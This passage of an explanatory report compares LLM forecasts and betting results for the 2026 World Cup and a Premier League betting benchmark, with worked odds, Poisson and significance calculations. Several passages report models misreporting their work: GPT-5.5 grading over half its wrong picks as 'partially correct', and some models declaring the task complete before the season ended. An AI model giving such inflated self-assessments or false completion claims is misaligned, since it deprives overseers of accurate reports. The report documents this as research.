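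Norway won 2–1. Ding then gave the system the score and asked what it had missed. It named Norway's counter-attacks and historical dominance, although its forecast had already mentioned the history. An LLM's explanation is also generated text and may not describe how it arrived at the probabilities.

The organiser of a comparison first decides whether the model can search, how long before the match it must answer, and whether the prompt asks for a score, an outcome or probabilities. One study of the same World Cup tested all three choices.

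### LLM-SoccerArena

Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SoccerArena*, tested seven models: Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Mistral Large 2512 and Qwen 3.7 Max. The team came from LMU Munich, the University of Cologne and Paderborn University. Each model forecast all 104 matches under every combination of these conditions:

- **Information:** "closed book", with only the model's own knowledge, or "open book", with web search
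- **Timing:** at the start of the tournament stage, 24 hours before kick-off or two hours before
- **Order:** the most likely score first, or the probabilities first

That makes 12 forecasts per model for each match, and 8,736 in all. The prompt gave the teams, stage, kick-off time and venue, but no form, injuries or odds. The models forecast the result after 90 minutes. A program checked that each answer was usable, for instance that the probabilities added up to 100%, and allowed one repair if it wasn't. The models needed 206 repairs, more than half of them for Mistral.

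The main measure was the Brier score. The study also recorded hit rates and exact scores, and awarded points as in an office prediction game: 5 for the exact score, 2 for the right goal difference and 1 for the right outcome.

#### How much web search helped

In the forecasts made 24 hours before kick-off, search improved the average Brier score from 0.535 to 0.512. The gain of 0.023 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.004 to 0.040, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

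The gain from search is also small compared with what the models achieved without it. Their closed-book forecasts already scored 0.132 better than the 0.667 that comes from giving each outcome a one-third chance, and search raised that margin to 0.155. The models therefore had about 85% of their advantage over this baseline before they looked anything up.

Models didn't always search when they were allowed to. Schröder and colleagues observed a search in 84.5% of the open-book forecasts, and the rate for individual models ranged from 48.4% to 100%. The gain from search also varied, from 0.035 for GPT-5.5 to about zero for Qwen, even though Qwen searched often. On average, search added about 11 cents and four seconds per forecast.

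The written explanations changed much more than the scores. With search, the share that mentioned recent form rose by 68 percentage points, betting odds by 60, and injuries or line-ups by 53. Some of the gain could therefore come from finding the odds, and that part would be weak evidence of the models' own judgement of football.

In the Shanghai Jiao Tong study, Wang and colleagues found no reliable gain from search, perhaps because the models without search already had a full briefing.

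#### How much late news helped

Open-book forecasts improved by only 0.005 between the start of the stage and 24 hours before kick-off, and by another 0.002 between then and two hours before kick-off. An injury can matter a great deal in one match, but it seldom makes the weaker team the favourite. The last forecasts may also have come too early for the most useful news, because teams usually announce their line-ups about an hour before kick-off.

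The following table covers the forecasts made two hours before kick-off, with search and with the probabilities first. It includes the probabilities implied by bookmakers' final odds, without their margin:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.497 | 63.5% |
| **Bookmakers' final odds** | 0.498 | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.500 | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.506 | 63.5% |
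| **Average of the seven models' probabilities** | 0.507 | 64.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.511 | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.517 | 61.5% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.518 | 65.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.529 | 60.1% |

Mistral had the best hit rate and the second-worst Brier score. If 1xBet Kazakhstan had compared its users with these seven models, the top model would have been Mistral on hit rate but Gemini on probabilities. In the 24-hour forecasts, no two models had a statistically significant difference in Brier score.

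#### Asking for a score or for probabilities

The order of the questions made almost no difference to the Brier score, but it changed the picks. When the probabilities came first, the models predicted a drawn score four percentage points more often, nearly always 1–1. The average probability they gave to a draw fell slightly.

The predicted score and the most probable outcome could therefore disagree. A model might rate a win for the first team as the most probable outcome and still name 1–1 as the most likely score. When the probabilities came first, the two disagreed in 38% of closed-book forecasts and 20% of open-book ones. An organiser who works out the outcome from the predicted score can therefore get quite different picks from one who uses the highest probability, even with the same model and answers.

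Schröder and colleagues compared each model's most and least confident forecasts, and the hit rate rose from 49.8% in the least confident group to 73.1% in the most confident. In Shianifar and Faiud's study, by contrast, the more confident assistants were no more accurate. A model's stated confidence can thus help separate its easier matches from its harder ones, even if it doesn't help compare one model with another.

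#### Why the models agree

The seven models gave very similar probabilities, with an average correlation of 0.943 between pairs of models. Ding found similar agreement among four systems that search the web, which made the same pick in 92% of matches. Ding suggests that systems that read the same web pages also make the same errors.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the models' predictions in LLM-SoccerArena were almost as similar without search as with it. The models had probably learned much the same things about the teams in training, so predictions from several chatbots are not fully independent.

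### Asking once before the tournament

A model that answers only once, before the first match, can't take into account later news or which teams reach the knockout rounds.

For group matches, the lack of news seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. The ten assistants in Shianifar and Faiud's single pre-tournament forecast averaged a group-stage hit rate of 59.7%. Ding's four systems, which answered a day before each match, got between 62.5% and 66.7%. The averages are about five points apart, or fewer than four matches out of 72, and different models and prompts could explain some of the gap. LLM-SoccerArena provides better evidence, because the same models answered the same question at different times, and timing had only a small effect.

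An early mistake in a single forecast of the whole tournament can leave a model predicting knockout matches that never take place. If 1xBet Kazakhstan's users could predict each knockout match once the teams were known, while the models had to fill in a bracket in June, the users had a large advantage unrelated to judgement.

LLM-SoccerArena also asked 15 questions about the whole tournament, once, before it began. Each of the seven models answered with and without search and in both question orders, which gives 28 answers per question:

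| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Winners of the 12 groups | 91.1% correct |
| The four semi-finalists | 3.29 correct on average; all four in 10 of 28 answers |
| Team of the top scorer | 25 of 28 chose France, correctly |
| Champion | 5 of 28 chose Spain, correctly; 18 chose France |

The figure for group winners is less impressive than it looks because the 28 answers for each group were nearly identical. All 28 were right in ten groups, and 26 were right in Group A. In Group K, all 28 chose Portugal, but Colombia won.

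A single answer about the champion can mislead in another way. On 12 June, LMU Munich's *FIFA World Cup* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 predicted Spain, while Mistral Large picked France. Across all the conditions, France got more than three times as many picks as Spain, though readers of that report could easily have concluded that the leading models favoured Spain.

### The seven-market study

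*WORLDCUP ARENA* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from the similarly titled Shanghai Jiao Tong study, gave the models more help. It tested six LLMs: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. All six had web search and ran at their highest reasoning setting.

Before each match, every model received the same prompt. It contained long dossiers on both teams, with squads, recent results and news, as well as the weather, the referee and the coaches. The researchers updated the dossiers throughout the tournament. The prompt also included a bookmaker's handicap, a virtual head start in goals for the weaker team. The handicap indicated which team the bookmaker favoured, and roughly by how much, before the models searched for anything.

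They then answered seven questions of the kind that bookmakers take bets on, which are called markets. All seven depended on the score after 90 minutes:

| Market | Points | Models' average | Simple alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner after the handicap | 4 | 54.5% | 53.8% (back the favourite) |
| Half-time and full-time results | 3 | 32.7% | 11.1% (guess at random) |
| Match outcome | 2 | 63.9% | 64.4% (back the favourite) |
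| More or fewer than 2.5 goals | 2 | 56.9% | 53.8% (always the commoner answer) |
| Both teams to score | 2 | 55.0% | 54.8% (always the commoner answer) |
| Exact score | 2 | 13.5% | 13.5% (always the commonest score) |
| Odd or even number of goals | 1 | 49.4% | 50.0% (guess at random) |

The more common answer is known only after the tournament, so the simple methods that rely on it have a small unfair advantage. Still, the models did little better than any of the simple methods, except random guessing at the combined half-time and full-time result, which had nine options.

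The 4,494 predictions consisted of 4,368 for the 104 matches, 72 of group winners and 54 about the tournament as a whole. Claude finished first with 897 points and GLM last with 813. When Wang, Bian and colleagues gave every day of matches equal weight, GPT-5.5 came first and Claude fifth.

#### Following the favourite

Always picking the bookmaker's favourite would have predicted 67 of the 104 outcomes correctly. The average model got just over 66 right, and only Claude, with 69, beat the favourite's total. The average was close to that total because each model picked the favourite in 85.6% to 90.4% of matches. On average, the models gained nothing by departing from the favourite.

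The six models agreed on the outcome in 76.0% of matches, well above their hit rate of 63.9%. A majority vote predicted 68 matches correctly, one fewer than Claude alone.

Voting works when forecasters make different mistakes. Suppose three people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 64% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

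0.64³ + 3 × 0.64² × 0.36 = 0.70, or 70%.

If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 64% of the time. The six LLMs were much closer to this second case. Averaging the probabilities in LLM-SoccerArena didn't help much either, improving the Brier score by 0.005 compared with the average model. The 13 systems in the Shanghai Jiao Tong study also shared some mistakes. For example, they all picked Spain to beat Cape Verde, but the match ended 0–0.

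#### Accuracy by round

The models' average hit rate was 64.4% in the group stage and 86.5% in the round of 32. It then fell to 52.1% in the round of 16, 45.8% in the quarter-finals and 8.3% in the semi-finals, when the dossiers were at their fullest. Wang, Bian and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends on how one-sided a match is, not on how much is known about the teams.

The first half of that is plausible, since strong teams play each other in the last rounds. Two semi-finals are too few to establish the second half. The favourite won neither, so even a model with excellent information could have got both wrong.

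The round-of-32 figure may also be too high. The study counts 27 draws in the tournament, but 29 matches were level after 90 minutes, so it may have recorded two extra-time wins as ordinary wins, as AIWC26 did with Belgium–Senegal and Argentina–Cape Verde.

### Why the models pick so few draws

The six AI models each predicted between 8 and 14 draws. Under a simple model of goals, a good forecaster should often pick even fewer, although Wang, Bian and colleagues treat the shortage of draws as a sign of excessive caution.

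Suppose the first team scores 1.6 goals on average in matches like this one, and the second team 1.0. The Poisson distribution turns an average into a probability for each number of goals. If the average is λ, the probability of exactly k goals is

P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1, with 0! equal to 1. This gives:

| Goals | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
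|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First team (average 1.6) | 20.2% | 32.3% | 25.8% | 13.8% | 7.9% |
| Second team (average 1.0) | 36.8% | 36.8% | 18.4% | 6.1% | 1.9% |

If the two teams' goals are independent, the probability of any score is the product of the two numbers. A 1–1 draw has a probability of 0.323 × 0.368, or 11.9%. Adding up all the possible draws gives

7.4% (0–0) + 11.9% (1–1) + 4.8% (2–2) + 0.8% (3–3) + 0.1% (higher scores) = 25%.

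The first team has about a 51% chance of winning and the second about 24%, which leaves about 25% for a draw. Over 100 such matches, someone who always picks the first team will be right about 51 times. Someone who picks 25 draws to match the expected number, but has to guess which matches they will be, and picks the first team in the rest will be right only about 45 times.

Even between equal teams, a win for either side is a better pick than a draw. The World Cup had 303 goals in 104 matches, or 2.9 per match. If two equal teams are expected to score that many between them, each has about a 38% chance of winning, and the chance of a draw is 25%. In this model, a draw becomes the most likely outcome only when two equal teams are expected to score fewer than about 1.8 goals between them. Real matches differ a little because, in exceptional cases, both teams may be content with a draw.

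The probabilities that the models gave to draws are a better test of their judgment than the number of draws they missed. In LLM-SoccerArena, the average probability was 24.7%, which corresponds to about 26 draws. There were 29, a difference that could easily be chance. Even so, the models seldom had a good reason to pick a draw in a particular match. The seven-market study collected only picks, so its data can't show whether a model underrated draws or was sensibly trying to get as many picks right as possible. If the aim was to get the most picks right, 8 to 14 draws may have been too many.

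#### The popularity of 2–1

The same model explains some of the LLMs' score predictions. In the example, the teams are expected to score 2.6 goals in total, but the two most likely scores, 1–0 and 1–1, have only one or two. In a Poisson distribution, the most likely number of goals is the average rounded down. If the average is a whole number, that number and the one below it are equally likely. A forecaster who picks the most likely score in every match will therefore predict too few goals over the tournament, as the six LLMs did.

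This is also why a model can sensibly predict both a 1–1 score and a win for the first team. If the second team's average is 1.1 goals instead of 1.0, 1–1 is the most likely single score, but the first team is still about twice as likely to win as to draw.

The models' most common prediction, 2–1, is harder to justify. It made up 28.0% of their picks, but in the Poisson model it is the most likely score only if the first team averages at least two goals and the second at least one. The average World Cup match had fewer than the three goals this requires.

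The questionnaire's format may partly explain the frequent 2–1 predictions. The seven answers had to be consistent with each other, and 2–1 is the lowest score that combines a win for the first team, goals for both teams and more than 2.5 goals in total. But the pattern also appeared outside this questionnaire, with 12 of the 13 systems in the Shanghai Jiao Tong study predicting 2–1 for the Netherlands against Japan.

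### Models built for football

Statisticians have used goal models of this kind for decades. A forecast by Achim Zeileis of the University of Innsbruck, Andreas Groll of TU Dortmund University and six colleagues shows how a purpose-built system differs from an LLM. Zeileis (2026), in *Football meets machine learning*, describes its four main inputs:

- each team's results over the past eight years, with more weight on recent matches
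- the odds of 24 bookmakers, after removing their profit margins
- ratings of individual players, based on the goal difference while they were on the pitch
- the players' estimated market values, from the website Transfermarkt

The system adds details such as FIFA ranking, the number of Champions League players and national income per person. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then estimates how many goals each team will score. Its training on the World Cups and European Championships between 2006 and 2024 determined how much weight it gives each input.

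A Poisson calculation then turns each team's expected goals into probabilities for the result. For the opening match, the expected goals were 1.9 for Mexico and 0.7 for South Africa. Zeileis (2026), in *Machine learning gives the U.S. a 1% chance of winning*, compares this step to rolling a pair of loaded dice, one for each team's goals. The calculation gave Mexico a 65% chance of winning and South Africa 14%, with a 21% chance of a draw.

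A computer then simulated the whole tournament 100,000 times, including extra time and penalties. Spain won 14.5% of the simulations, England and France 12.4% each, Germany 11.2%, Portugal 8.9% and Argentina 8.2%.

Simulation keeps the probabilities consistent because exactly four teams reach the semi-finals in each simulated tournament, so the 48 teams' chances of getting there must add up to four. LLM-SoccerArena asked its models for the same 48 probabilities, and several of the sets they produced didn't add up to four. An LLM can generate a plausible number for each team without the total being right.

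The statistical system is also easier to inspect, because its makers can change one input and see how the prediction changes. But it can use only the information they give it, whereas an LLM with search can find news of an injury without anyone having planned for it. Neither is fully independent of the bookmakers, since Zeileis's system uses their odds directly and LLMs often find those odds online.

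It isn't possible to say whether LLMs or classical football models predicted matches better. Schröder and colleagues considered comparing their LLMs with several classical models, but left the classical models out because they couldn't verify when the forecasts were made or reproduce them faithfully.

Spain won, but one correct champion is little evidence of the system's quality. According to the Technical University of Munich (TUM), the same group's favourite for the 2022 World Cup was Brazil, at around 15%, but Argentina won. In the University of Innsbruck's *2026 World Cup*, Groll says he is more interested in whether the teams the group expects to go far actually do. Three of its four most likely champions for 2026 reached the semi-finals, and Argentina got there instead of the fourth, Germany. The LLMs in LLM-SoccerArena picked four semi-finalists directly and got an average of 3.29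 right.

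## Bookmaker odds and betting returns

A bookmaker's customers see a good forecast before they make their own. The app lists odds for every match, and the outcome with the lowest odds, the favourite, is the one the bookmaker considers most likely. Someone who knows nothing about football can therefore predict well by picking the favourite in all 104 matches.

In the Shanghai Jiao Tong study, BetVictor's favourite was the right pick in 68.3% of matches. The Lenovo and Migu contest covered the same matches and apparently used the same rule for extra time, so always picking the favourite would have beaten its average model by almost four percentage points and its average person by more than 11. The six LLMs that Wang, Bian and colleagues tested also did slightly worse on average than picking the favourite.

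1xBet Kazakhstan's active users could have beaten the AI models by following the bookmaker's odds, without any judgement of football. Suppose the users predicted 67% of matches correctly, the models predicted 63%, and always picking the favourite would have got 68%. The headline claim that users beat the models would be true, but the users would have done better by picking the favourite every time. To show skill, they would have to outperform that strategy on the same matches, with the favourites determined by the odds available when they made their picks.

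Odds are hard to beat because mistakes in them cost money. If a bookmaker offers too much on a team, people who notice will bet on it, and the bookmaker will usually lower the odds to limit its losses. The odds therefore come to reflect injuries, statistical models and the opinions of people willing to risk money. Ding uses them as a human baseline, although they aren't a purely human forecast.

### From odds to probabilities

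Decimal odds give the amount that a winning bet pays back for each unit staked, including the stake. A $10 bet at 1.80 pays back $18, a profit of $8. Dividing 1 by the odds gives the implied probability, which is how often the bet must win for the bettor to break even. Here is an example for one match:

| Outcome | Decimal odds | Implied probability | After removing the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
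| First team wins | 1.80 | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| Draw | 3.60 | 27.8% | 26.7% |
| Second team wins | 4.80 | 20.8% | 20.0% |
| Total | | 104.2% | 100% |

Exactly one of the three outcomes will happen, so their true probabilities add up to 100%. The extra 4.2 points are the bookmaker's margin. The last column shows each implied probability divided by the total, the method used in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019). If those probabilities are right, a bet on the first team pays back 0.533 × 1.80 = 0.96 of the stake on average. The other two bets pay back the same share, so the bettor loses 4% on average whichever outcome they back.

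In practice, bookmakers spread the margin unevenly, as *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) points out. People who back likely outcomes tend to lose less than people who back unlikely ones. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) found that this favourite–longshot bias was weaker for draws than for wins. Because of the bias, simple division tends to make the favourite's probability slightly too low. That can affect the bookmaker's Brier score, but not its hit rate, because the favourite stays the same.

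### Hit rate and profit

The average return on a bet is the hit rate multiplied by the odds, minus 1. Consider two people who each place 100 bets of $10, always at the same odds:

| | Backs strong favourites | Takes more risk |
|---|---|---|
| Odds | 1.45 | 2.40 |
| Hit rate | 65% | 45% |
| Paid back from $1,000 | $942.50 | $1,080 |
| Return | −5.75% | +8% |
| Hit rate needed to break even | 69.0% | 41.7% |

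The first person is right much more often but loses money, so they would easily win a contest scored on correct picks and finish last in one scored on profit.

A claim that bettors "outperformed" AI could refer to correct picks or to profits. If 1xBet Kazakhstan counted correct picks, its users may have beaten the models and still lost money to the company. If it compared profits, the users may have been right less often than the models, and one large win could have decided the result. Both sides could also have lost money, with the users losing less. A comparison of profits also needs rules for assigning odds and stakes to the AI predictions, since a chatbot that only names a winner specifies neither.

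In the example match, a bettor who thinks a draw has a 30% chance should expect an 8% profit from betting on it at odds of 3.60, because 0.30 × 3.60 = 1.08. Bettors call this a value bet, even though the bettor still thinks the first team is more likely to win. It makes money in the long run only if the bettor's probability is more accurate than the bookmaker's by enough to cover the bookmaker's margin.

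### WC2026-Agents

Ding tested both forecasting and betting performance in the study that introduced the WC2026-Agents dataset. The four models forecast each match a day ahead and could bet up to $100 in virtual money on it. Bookmaker odds served as a fifth forecaster and set the payouts. Most were one bookmaker's opening odds, and the average margin was about 5%. Opening odds should be easier to beat than final odds because they come out before late news.

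These were the forecasting results over all 104 matches:

| Forecaster | Correct picks | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bookmaker's odds** | 71 | 0.4688 | 0.807 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69 | 0.4705 | 0.806 | 11.6 points |
| Grok | 71 | 0.4706 | 0.803 | 9.7 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 0.4729 | 0.814 | 11.1 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68 | 0.4828 | 0.820 | 6.8 points |

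Log loss, another score for probabilities, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise the score sharply.

The best models and the bookmaker's odds were about equally good, which is a fairer summary than Ding's conclusion that no model beat the market. The bookmaker had the best overall Brier score, but it led Claude by only 0.0017, and Claude and Grok both had a slightly better log loss. Every model except Gemini had a better Brier score than the bookmaker in the knockout stage, and Gemini had a better one in the group stage.

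The models' probabilities were so close to the bookmaker's that the models had little chance to do much better or worse. For a win by the first team, the correlation was between 0.97 and 0.99. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast, GPT-5.5 in 92% and Gemini in only 12%, yet Gemini's probabilities also followed the odds closely. Gemini may have used odds without mentioning them, or drawn similar conclusions from the same football news.

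The four models differed on the most likely outcome in eight matches, all of them close. In each, three models predicted the same result and the fourth, which was Gemini in six of the eight, predicted another.

#### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Ding sorted each model's top picks into ten bands by stated probability and compared the average probability in each band with the share of picks that were right. The calibration error is the average gap between the two, with more weight on bands with more picks.

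All four models were underconfident, meaning their top picks won more often than their probabilities implied. Gemini had the smallest calibration error but the worst Brier score, which can happen because calibration doesn't measure how well a forecaster separates likely wins from unlikely ones. For example, if the first-listed team wins 45% of all matches, a forecaster who gives it a 45% chance every time is perfectly calibrated on that outcome, but the forecasts don't show which matches it is more likely to win.

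#### Returns

The models' bets differed much more than their forecasts:

| Model | Bets | Total staked | Profit | Return on stakes | Bets won | Share against the favourite | Return on those bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 104 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% | 67.3% | 5% | +33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% | 50.9% | 36% | −14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% | 63.1% | 14% | −12% |
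| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% | 32.9% | 58% | −24% |

The outcome Claude rated most likely occurred in about two thirds of matches, but Claude won only a third of its bets. It often backed draws and underdogs because it thought the odds on them were too generous. This is a sensible way to seek a profit, but here the odds were more accurate than Claude's corrections to them. Claude also tended to stake more when it was less confident, whereas Grok staked more when it was more confident, with a correlation of 0.85 between stake and confidence.

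Ding reports in the abstract that all four models lost money betting against the market, but Grok made a 33% return on its five such bets. Five bets are too few to suggest that Grok could beat the bookmaker. GPT-5.5 also placed more than twice as large a share of its bets against the favourite as Gemini did, yet had a higher overall return. Gemini made more money only because it staked almost six times as much.

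Staking $100 on the favourite in every match made $1,041, a return of 10.0%. That was more money than any model made, and only Grok had a higher percentage return.

After each match, the models received the final score and graded their own forecasts, but these grades were very unreliable. Gemini marked 86% of its incorrect picks as wrong, Grok 61%, Claude 49% and GPT-5.5 36%. GPT-5.5 marked more than half of its incorrect picks as "partially correct".

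#### Extra time probably inflated the profits

An ordinary 1X2 bet on a team loses if the team wins only in extra time. Ding describes this rule but doesn't seem to have applied it to all the knockout matches.

The favourite was the correct pick in 23 of the 32 knockout matches and the wrong pick in nine. But nine matches were level after 90 minutes, and Ding also lists at least three upsets in normal time: Norway beat Brazil, Belgium beat the United States and Spain beat France. Under the 90-minute rule, the favourite should have been the wrong pick at least 12 times, unless a draw was the favourite in some matches, which is rare.

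The numbers make sense if the five matches decided in extra time counted as wins. Other studies are consistent with this. Picking the bookmaker's favourite gave 71 correct predictions in the Shanghai Jiao Tong study, which counted extra time, and 66 in LLM-SoccerArena, which didn't. Ding's total is also 71.

The effect on profits could be large. The 71 winning $100 bets on favourites paid back $11,441, or about $161 each. If five of them should have lost, the profit from backing favourites would fall by about $800 to around $235, a return of roughly 2%. Gemini's average stake was $84, so five winning bets of that size would have returned $420 in stakes alone. If it backed all five extra-time winners, its $322 profit would become a loss. Grok's profit would also shrink.

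The error would also explain some of the underconfidence. Five extra correct picks raise a hit rate over 104 matches by 4.8 percentage points, and the calibration errors range from 6.8 to 11.6 points. The error affects the comparison between the models and the odds less, because all five forecasters had the same knockout hit rate and probably gained from the same matches.

### KellyBench

The World Cup gives bettors 104 matches over 39 days, while a Premier League season gives them 380 over more than nine months. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) at General Reasoning, an AI company in London, used the 2023–24 Premier League season to test whether AI models could make money over this longer period.

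Each model started with a sum of virtual money and went through the season one matchday at a time. It saw the fixtures and the bookmakers' odds shortly before kick-off, placed its bets and then received the results. It could bet on the match outcome or on whether there would be more or fewer than 2.5 goals. The bookmakers' margin was about 5.3%. The model had to place at least one bet per matchday, even if only for a penny.

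The models had match results since 1993, player statistics since 2008 and past odds, but no internet access. They wrote their own programs to predict matches and choose bets.

#### How much to stake

The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a rule that John Kelly published in 1956 for deciding how much to bet. If p is the probability of winning and r is the profit per unit staked, which is the decimal odds minus 1, the share of one's money to stake is

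f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r.

For the earlier bets with a 45% chance of winning at odds of 2.40, r is 1.40:

f = (1.40 × 0.45 − 0.55) / 1.40 = 0.057, or 5.7%.

The Kelly criterion calculates what share of a bankroll to stake from the estimated probability and the odds. For a 65% chance at odds of 1.45, the result is negative, which means no bet. If the probabilities are right, staking this way gives the fastest long-term growth. If they are too optimistic, the stakes are too high, so many professional bettors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount.

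#### What the models made

Grady and colleagues ran each of five models through the season five times. The return below is how much the starting money grew or shrank, not the profit per dollar staked, so it isn't comparable with the World Cup returns above.

| Bettor | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Average number of bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human betting specialist** | +5.1% | – | – | 39 |
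| **Human AI researcher** | −4.3% | – | – | 140 |
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 202 |
| **Dixon–Coles model** | −15.4% | – | – | 249 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 221 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 360 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 178 |

All five AI models lost money on average. Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything. The Dixon–Coles model, a statistical method from 1997 that predicts goals, did better than three of the AI models, but GPT-5.4 and Claude both lost less than it did. The study incorrectly states in one sentence that Dixon–Coles beat all five.

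Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) covered the first release in April, which tested eight systems. The later version left out three of them, including Grok 4.20. Two of Grok's three runs had stopped early because the model declared the season over, and the third had gone bankrupt.

#### Why they lost

Claude's first matchday in one run shows how a forecasting error turns into a loss. Newly promoted Burnley hosted the champions, Manchester City. The odds on Burnley were 8.0, which implied a 12.5% chance of winning, but Claude's program estimated 40.1%. At that probability, each pound staked on Burnley would return £3.21 on average. Claude staked £17 on Burnley, £6 on a draw and £5 on fewer than 2.5 goals. Manchester City won 3–0, and Claude lost all £28, nearly 13% of its money.

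A program that selects value bets picks the matches where its probabilities differ most from those implied by the odds, which are also the matches where its probabilities are most likely to be wrong. The program had very little recent Premier League data on Burnley, and 22 of the 25 runs had no general method for handling promoted teams. On the bets they placed, all five models had a worse average log loss than the odds.

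Some losses had little to do with football. In eight runs, the model declared the task complete before the season ended. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct Kelly formula but never used it, then accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. Other models discussed careful staking but then bet round amounts.

The models could also do better with more guidance. In three further runs, Grady and colleagues gave Claude a checklist that betting experts had written to grade the strategies. Claude lost only 0.7% on average, although it didn't follow all of the advice.

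The season ended before the test, so the models had probably seen the results in training. GPT-5.4 even recalled the Burnley score, but it followed its program's recommendation instead. The instructions required the models to bet by fixed rules, and Grady and colleagues found no sign that they cheated. Any effect of knowing the results should have helped the models, so it can't explain why they lost.

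#### The human results

The betting specialist, who had two years of experience with football models, and the AI researcher, who had no experience of sports betting, each had a week to build a model. The specialist tried around 260 kinds of information and kept fewer than ten, because most of the apparent advantages disappeared in further tests.

The specialist was the only one in the table to make a profit on average, but that profit came from 39 bets in one season. By the specialist's own probabilities, those bets had a 38% chance of losing money overall. All three profitable AI runs made more than 5.1%. The study therefore gives some evidence that a specialist can bet more carefully than an AI model from early 2026, but no evidence that ordinary football fans would do better than either.

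KellyBench also shows how much a comparison of profits can depend on the stakes. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it couldn't beat the odds and bet only a penny on 60% of matchdays, so it kept most of its money. Someone who bet a penny on every matchday would have finished ahead of all five models' averages without predicting anything well. If 1xBet Kazakhstan compared money won or lost, its users could have beaten the AI models just by betting less.

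## How much of a lead can be luck

A World Cup has only 104 matches, so luck can easily move a forecaster several places up or down a table. Suppose someone has a 65% chance of picking each outcome correctly. They should expect about 68 correct picks, but 60 or 75 wouldn't be surprising. The standard error measures the typical size of this luck. For a true hit rate p and n matches, it is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.65 × 0.35 / 104) = 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points.

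About 95% of results fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so this forecaster's hit rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 74% without any change in skill. Halving that range would take four times as many matches.

The formula assumes that all matches are equally hard to predict. If the forecaster had an 80% chance of predicting correctly in half of them and 50% in the other half, the standard error would be 4.4 points, so the assumption makes little difference.

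Real forecasts have similar margins of error. In LLM-SoccerArena, Schröder and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 24-hour forecasts had a hit rate of 63.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54.0% to 72.6%. They calculated the interval with the bootstrap, which draws matches at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the hit rate thousands of times to see how much it varies.

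### Comparing two forecasters on the same matches

Two forecasters who predict the same matches share much of their luck. When Cape Verde held Spain to a draw, nearly everyone lost a point, so the match didn't separate them. The gap between two forecasters depends only on the matches that one got right and the other got wrong.

Suppose A alone was right in 14 matches and B alone in 8, so A leads by six matches, or 5.8 percentage points. If the two were equally skilled, each of those 22 matches would be like a coin toss, and 22 tosses split at least as unevenly as 14–8 about 29% of the time. A's lead is therefore weak evidence of greater skill.

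The same lead can be much stronger evidence if the forecasters differ in fewer matches:

| A alone right | B alone right | A's lead | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 8 | 6 matches | 29% |
| 10 | 4 | 6 matches | 18% |
| 6 | 0 | 6 matches | 3% |

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. The smallest lead that can pass this test is six matches, and it passes only if B was never right when A was wrong. A 5–0 split in either direction would happen by chance 6.25% of the time.

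A lead that fails the test may still reflect a real difference. If one forecaster were truly three points better, and the two differed as often as A and B did, a comparison would need about 1,800 matches, or more than 17 World Cups, to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

#### Claude and GPT-5.5 in AIWC26

The paired test requires each forecaster's picks, and OMGMOG lists them for all five AI models in the AIWC26 group stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted seven more outcomes correctly than GPT-5.5. The two were both right or both wrong in 61 of the 72 matches. Only Claude was right in nine matches, and only GPT-5.5 was right in two (Netherlands–Japan and Norway–France).

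If each of the 11 matches were equally likely to favor either model, a split of 9–2 or wider in either direction would have a probability of 6.5%. In eight of the nine matches that favored Claude, GPT-5.5 had predicted a 1–1 draw and one team won, so most of the gap comes from GPT-5.5's preference for draws.

Belshaw (2026), in *Using AI to predict the outcome of World Cup games*, asked a chatbot whether the gap was significant and got a probability of 23%. That calculation treats the two hit rates as if they came from different matches, so it ignores the luck the models shared.

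The 6.5% is too low for a different reason. Claude and GPT-5.5 had the highest and lowest hit rates among the models, and the largest gap in a table will often look significant even if all the entrants are equally good. Seven entrants make 21 pairs, so with a 5% threshold we would expect about one pair to look different by chance.

Claude also predicted seven more outcomes correctly than Human 1.0, but the post doesn't list his picks. That lead would pass the 5% test only if he was right and Claude wrong in at most one match.

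### The best of many

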